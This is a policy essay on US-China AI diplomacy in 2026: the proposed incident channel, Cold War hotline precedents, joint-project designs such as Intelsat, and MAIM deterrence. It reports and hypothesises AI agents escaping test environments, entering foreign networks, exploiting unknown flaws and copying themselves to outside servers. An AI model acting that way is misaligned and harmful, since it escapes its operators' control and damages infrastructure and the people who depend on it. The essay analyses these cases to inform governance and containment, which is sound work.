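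Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later.

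### Where the two accounts differ

Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two lists and adds what each side reported after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

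| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
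| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the term "super intelligence". The disagreement over the term is harmless as long as Trump uses it for all AI. If a later agreement used it in its usual, narrower sense, a government could argue that an ordinary AI agent loose in a power company's network did not count as an incident.

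Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, described a somewhat broader aim. He said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

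The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The narrower version would leave much to machines, including missile defence on ships and perhaps small cyberattacks. Under either version, an officer who approved a hundred targets a minute would arguably be "involved".

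Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites Xinhua. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a military commitment. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered far less, but both governments published it in nearly the same words. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

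There is also little sign that the incident channel is operating. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 3 October, a week after the summit, Bessent was still saying that the United States would propose a warning system. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six weeks later the two governments had not told the public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, counted the New York meeting as the first round of the dialogue and reported that the second would be on 27 November. It is unclear what that round produced.

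### Two Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took about half a day to receive, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington. It used a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone people often picture. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hurried interpreter making a mistake. Operators tested the line every hour.

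The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried both reassurance and a threat in its first serious use, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Soviet commanders could compare the message with what the aircraft did. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

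The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 added rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships without limiting their number. The ships had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, to use set signals, not to aim guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, and to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints.

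Neither arrangement needed trust or inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship had kept away and both navies wanted to avoid losing sailors in an accident. But the 1972 rules dealt mainly with the high seas, which left gaps. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

An AI agreement could borrow some of these rules. The two countries could promise not to run hacking tests on networks connected to the internet, or require developers to put an identifying code in their agents' traffic, as ships use signals. But an agent is much harder to see than a destroyer, and one trying to avoid detection may drop its code. Victims will often not know where an agent came from until somebody tells them.

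### What a warning is worth

A warning can be useful even when the receiver does not trust the sender. Suppose officials in Beijing find an American AI agent in a Chinese network, and at first think an attack and an accident equally likely. They expect Washington to report 90 per cent of accidents. They also expect it to lie about 30 per cent of attacks by reporting them as accidents. If a warning arrives, the chance that this was an attack is

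(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25 per cent

If no warning arrives, the chance rises to 88 per cent, because Washington would probably have reported an accident. The result changes if American officials usually hear about accidents too late to report them:

| Share of accidents that Washington reports in time | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
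| 90 per cent | 25 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 43 per cent | 54 per cent |

In the second row, Beijing learns very little from the channel. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the channel depends on domestic laws and monitoring. OpenAI's alarm went off six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, too late for American officials to warn anyone during it.

Technical detail makes a warning harder to fake. If the sender has to list the addresses the agent used and the times it connected, the victim can compare them with its own records. If this cut the share of attacks accompanied by a false warning from 30 to 10 per cent, a warning in the first row would lower the chance of an attack to 10 per cent.

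### An escaped agent in a Chinese port

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would show that an agent inside the other's infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Suppose a Californian company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes the test environment and enters the network that schedules cranes at a large Chinese port. Six hours later, the company's monitors raise an alarm, and the company calls the US government.

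The first step is for an official in Washington to tell Beijing that an American company has lost control of an agent, and to send the time of entry, the addresses and the stolen passwords it used. The message needs to reach somebody in Beijing who can contact the port in the middle of the night. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade now lead the dialogue, so other people would have to staff the line. They would also have to be willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

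Beijing will then ask whether the agent is still running, whether it has entered other networks or copied itself, and whether any part of the US government was directing it. Washington can answer the first question from the company's records, but may have only a partial answer to the second. It will deny that any part of the government was directing the agent, and Beijing cannot confirm the denial. Chinese engineers can check the addresses and times in the US account, which makes the rest of it more believable but doesn't prove it.

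Both sides contain the agent. The company shuts it down and cancels its access, while the port disconnects the affected computers and changes its passwords. The two governments face a harder choice if the agent got in through a security flaw that nobody else knows about, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The port cannot fix the flaw unless Washington describes it, but Chinese intelligence could then use the same flaw against American ports. And if the agent has copied itself to a rented server in Singapore, neither government can switch it off without help from Singapore.

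After that, the channel is of no further use. Beijing may want the agent's full records, compensation for the port, and an end to similar tests until the company has fixed its safeguards, but Washington can refuse all three. The channel gives China no right to send an inspector, and no third party would rule on the dispute. The channel also works badly if the agent belonged to an intelligence service, because the sender would have a reason to stay silent or lie.

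All this assumes that the two governments would recognise the escape as an incident, but they have not published a definition. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the Straits Times article whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised the same doubt about what each side would have to report. A workable first definition could be narrow, such as any AI system that enters another country's networks without its operator's permission. It should also cover suspected cases, because a government that waits until it is certain will usually report too late.

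### Whether two governments are enough

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the systems likely to cause trouble. An accident between the two countries is also the kind most likely to lead to war. Two governments can settle details quickly, as the American and Soviet navies did when they began negotiating in October 1971 and reached an agreement less than eight months later. Without a small bilateral step, there may be no agreement at all, since Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

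But Australia's was the first government known to have had an OpenAI agent in its files, and nothing in the September texts would entitle it to a warning. An escaped agent can run on servers in third countries, as in the Singapore example, and developers elsewhere can retrain models that American and Chinese companies have published. The two powers could even use a private channel to keep quiet about a failure that other countries need to know about.

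Smaller countries have a broader worry about deals between great powers. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that included a pledge to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, as saying of that pledge, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." He was not talking about AI, but governments that had no part in the September talks could say much the same.

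Two governments seem to be enough for the channel's first purpose, which is to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Containment requires more governments, because whichever country hosts the server has to act, and two governments have no claim to set rules for everyone. Bilateral agreements can spread, though. Britain signed its own incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and France, Italy, Canada and West Germany followed before the end of the decade. Twenty countries would need 190 separate channels to link every pair, so for a group that large, a single convention on early warning, like the one governments adopted after Chernobyl, would make more sense.

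### Rivalry during the talks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own.

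American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It can pass on abilities without the original model's safeguards, so it is partly a safety problem. But resolving an accusation of copying takes lawyers and months of gathering evidence. If the two governments handled such disputes through the incident channel, complaints could crowd out the emergencies it is meant for.

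Each side suspects the other of using safety to gain an advantage. Global Times treated the American companies' call for pacing as a way to hold China back. Trump expressed the opposite fear to reporters after the September summit, saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to "open it up". On X, Kratsios repeated the warning against global governance that he had given the Security Council. These positions allow for warnings about accidents but leave very little room for limits on training.

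Rivalry does not necessarily prevent a narrow agreement. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War. On 8 May 1972, President Nixon announced that American forces were mining North Vietnamese harbours, which Soviet ships used. The two countries still signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement 17 days later.

However, the navies ran that agreement themselves and kept meeting every year through the worst periods of the 1980s. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, according to United Daily News, and the trade truce that the two presidents extended in September expires in January 2027. China has broken off talks over unrelated disputes before. It suspended military and climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks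 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel would be safer if it were run by technical staff who kept responding even when trade negotiations stopped.

In June 2026 the American government extended its use of export controls from chips to models, suspending foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This power could help contain a dangerous model as long as the model runs only on a company's own servers. Anthropic did not sell its models in China, so the suspension probably harmed customers in friendly countries more than it harmed China. The governments of those countries now have a reason to build their own models or ask for a share in a common project.

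## A shared project or deterrence instead of a council

Governments whose citizens lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could ask for a share in building such models. In a joint project, several countries would pay for frontier AI, run it together and divide the benefits. Deterrence, a rival approach, could begin without any agreement. Each power would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could disable the attempt. Supporters of both approaches hope to prevent a dangerous race without first creating a council in which the leading powers hold vetoes.

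### CERN and Intelsat

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for joint research. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that few of them could afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovakia. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

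A laboratory like this would suit alignment research, because members could share the cost and publishing the results would lower the alignment tax for every developer. It would be a poor place to develop frontier models, because publishing a dangerous model gives everyone access to it. CERN also never had to stop anyone else from doing physics, so a laboratory modeled on it would leave companies free to keep racing.

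Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat as a less familiar precedent. Intelsat owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Members invested money and paid for the service, and in return received a share of the profits and access to the technology. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

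Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed support from another 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these, including contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days.

Suppose the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia wanted to give a contract to an American company and every European member objected. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the proposal would have 68.6 per cent in favour and 31.4 per cent against.

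| Voting rule | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than 50 per cent | Passes, even on American votes alone |
| Intelsat's rule for important decisions | 72.6 per cent | Fails |
| The same rule after 60 days | 68.6 per cent | Just passes |
| A veto for every member | No votes against | Fails |

The Europeans could delay this contract but not stop it. The United States could block anything, because the other members had only 39.9 per cent between them. If every member had held a veto, any single European country could have stopped the contract for good. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

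Weighted votes work best when one member is clearly the strongest. If the United States and China had equal shares in an AI project, a rule that required both to agree would again give each a veto. If one had a larger share, the other could be outvoted on matters affecting its own security. This helps explain why most designs for a joint project start with allies.

Intelsat also shows how quickly allies can act. The United States committed itself by law to an international system in August 1962, the members signed their first agreements two years later, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. To move this fast, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. An AI project could start quickly on the same terms only if its early decisions were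 reversible. If the first powerful system gave its host a lasting advantage, the host would have little reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

### MAGIC and the allied partnership

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a much stricter project in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would put safety first and work under tight security. Member states would fund it together, share its benefits and ban all other advanced AI development, though companies could still build narrow systems such as medical software. The proposal leaves open how to persuade governments to accept the ban and enforce it. MAGIC would therefore need something like the treaty that MIRI's researchers later drafted, with one laboratory exempt from the limits.

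Belfield, who also proposed an IAEA for AI, outlines a more gradual project led by the United States. Allied governments and companies would agree on a pilot, expand it if it worked, and then bring the remaining frontier projects into it. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. He argues that the partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country.

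A shared project could also be more secure. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Protecting a few shared sites would be easier than protecting every company's data centres, but a successful thief would take the world's best model.

The cost of the largest training runs makes sharing attractive. Belfield estimated that by 2030 these runs would require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. By comparison, COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money.

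### Whether one project would end the race

Merging competitors should help even if some stay outside. In the 2013 race model, with full enmity and full information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. Ideally, an American and allied project would reduce the risk further, because pooling talent and chips might give it a larger lead. With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity, the leader in that model adopts a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent risk of disaster. But if China responded by spending more and the lead shrank to 0.2, the risk would rise to 80 per cent.

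Intelsat's history is only weak evidence that a rival excluded from a shared project would stay small. Intersputnik, the competing system the Soviet Union started in 1971, did stay small. But most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so the country had little need for a global network. China already has frontier AI developers and much stronger reasons to compete.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They note that in 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. China might see an allied project with similar aims in much the same way. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, after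 the allies have combined their projects. China would then be negotiating from its weakest position, as the Soviet Union would have been under the Baruch Plan.

Bringing China in from the start would do more to end the race, and Forethought accepts that it could reduce the risk of war. It would also slow the negotiations and require the two countries to share technology with military uses. The United States would give up a lead, and China would need to trust that an American host could not shut it out.

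### Power inside a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit of such a project depends on it having a monopoly on developing AGI and limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. These aims conflict because a monopoly removes the competitors who might resist a government that abused the technology.

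The proposal borrows Intelsat's system of weighted voting and gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. If decisions needed only a simple majority, American officials could win every vote alone, including a vote to release a model that British and Japanese testers considered unsafe. Allies would have real influence only if such decisions required a larger majority.

Voting rules may not be enough either. If the data centres and a working copy of the model were in the United States, a president could order staff to ignore a vote. The proposal therefore spreads control of the chips and the model among the members. Allies would also have some leverage, since the Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that American companies cannot yet replace. But withholding future chips would not disable the ones the host country already had.

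A single project would also lose some of the checks that competitors provide. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of a failure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Outside evaluators could replace some of this scrutiny if they could publish their findings.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it thought the rival could use the project to dominate it. If every power expected such sabotage, none would try to gain dominance through AI. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

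Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

smallest prize = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12. If the other side protects its weapons and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 910. In that model, the race to AGI has no such protection because the winner faces no second strike.

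MAIM would fill this gap by stopping the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several critics who judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. It says MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible, because the expectation of losing the project is the deterrent.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given the claims before it. It assumes the United States is the leader, though the roles could be reversed.

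| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70 per cent |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60 per cent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 per cent |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plausible argument can have an unlikely conclusion. China might also doubt that superintelligence would defeat its nuclear forces, which would give it less reason to risk sabotage.

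In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI systems did research without human help might turn a short lead into a very large one.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

For deterrence to work, each side would have to recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could do this in his commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Counting chips and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in sudden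 jumps, at many sites at once. Spies who monitor a project could also steal its methods, which would help their own country in the race.

False alarms are as serious as missed projects. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Spies detect 80 per cent of real bids, and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid is

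(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

An immediate attack would therefore hit a less threatening project seven times in ten. The numbers are invented, but the problem is likely whenever real bids are rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want the powers to add inspections and other verification to their spying, and expect the threat of sabotage to give them a reason to agree. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis calls this reasoning circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it would get them only if its threat already worked. Spying could provide initial information, but it probably wouldn't be reliable enough to justify a major attack.

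### Whether threats would deter

A threat must also be able to change the rival's decision. Let q be the probability that a project survives sabotage, G the gain if it succeeds, and C the extra cost of being attacked compared with holding back. Racing makes sense if

q × G > (1 − q) × C

If G is 100 and C is 10, sabotage deters only if the project has less than about a 9 per cent chance of surviving. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be that effective. Developers can return to saved versions of a model, and in war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached.

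A state could raise C by threatening attacks on targets outside AI. At C = 100, a 50 per cent chance of survival is low enough to deter, but this turns MAIM into a threat of general war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that C could instead be close to zero, because a country that stops its own project loses nearly as much as it would if a rival destroyed it. In that case, the country may as well try.

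Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by suggesting that the threat could apply only to the most dangerous methods. A country that avoided them would keep the rest of its AI industry and so have something to lose. A country that went ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They also think frontier projects are vulnerable for now, because huge data centres are hard to hide and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

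Willingness to attack is harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk nuclear war if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

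### A line that both sides recognise

Hendrycks and his co-authors chose "intelligence recursion" as a line that states should not cross. In intelligence recursion, AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own rather than helping human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for them to do so.

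He also points out that a country can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Automated research by 2026 supports his point. Anthropic's agents proposed and tested alignment methods by themselves that August, but people had chosen the problems and the tests. It is hard to say how much of that human role agents would have to take over before another government should object.

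Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested what they meant. However, taking down a power grid is visible, while a company that gradually gives its AI more of the research may cross an unclear line without anyone deciding to.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. These are easier to monitor, but limiting them would also delay useful AI.

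### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

MAIM includes a ladder of responses, from limited covert interference to open attacks, so that a rival has chances to back down. Its supporters also want data centres built far from cities to reduce deaths if they are attacked. They want governments to avoid protecting data centres in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation.

This last recommendation conflicts with protecting models from theft. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and disrupt them without physical attacks. Criminals could use some of the same weaknesses. Some defences might prevent theft while still allowing sabotage, for example by guarding the model more closely than the power supply, but a rival may not be able to tell them from defences against sabotage.

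Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence and say that the country seeking dominance is the aggressor. A government can easily believe it is acting in self-defence, so both sides in a crisis might claim to be doing so. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

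Both of Rehman's co-authors have also proposed ways to reduce the fear that makes an attack tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Resilience is safer if neither side can gain a decisive lead, but if one can, it may protect the project that its rival fears.

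### What the events of 2026 add

The attack on Hugging Face weakens the case for MAIM because OpenAI's own alarm came only after the attack had ended, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than OpenAI. An escaped agent like OpenAI's could also damage a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage. Deterrence may work even if the victim doesn't know who was responsible, but the victim must know to avoid retaliating against an innocent country. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help with this if both sides used it.

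The summer's pauses provide no evidence that deterrence works, because the companies were responding mainly to faults in their own systems. The 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites left inspectors still unable, a year later, to confirm where its enriched uranium was. A physical attack on an AI project might similarly destroy the access each side needs to judge what remains of it.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes a joint project more attractive to allied governments, but it also shows why they might distrust an American guarantee of access. The US government has so far preferred voluntary agreements with its own companies and rejected new global structures. An allied project does not have to be global, but the US government would still have to let other countries vote on American technology.

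### The five requirements without a council

Neither approach escapes the five matters that any coordination scheme has to settle.

| Requirement | Joint project | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The founders choose, and most designs leave China out at first | Any state able to threaten a project, whether or not it has agreed |
| A precise rule | Clear if all frontier training must take place inside the project | Unclear unless states agree on an earlier line, such as a compute limit |
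| Verification | Members can see inside, but outsiders still need inspection | Spying at first, with inspections only if rivals accept them |
| Deciding on a breach | Members vote, but have no authority over outsiders | Each state decides for itself |
| Enforcement | Loss of access to shared models and chips | Sabotage, with a risk of war |

A joint project could meet all five among its own members if the host country accepted votes it lost. It would do much less about a Chinese laboratory or a secret project elsewhere. To control those, the members would need outsiders to accept limits, inspectors and penalties, which are most of what a treaty would contain.

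Deterrence applies even to countries that refuse to sign an agreement, and no veto can block the penalty. But the state that suspects a violation would also judge the evidence and carry out the attack. It could act on a false alarm without having to submit the evidence to a neutral body first.
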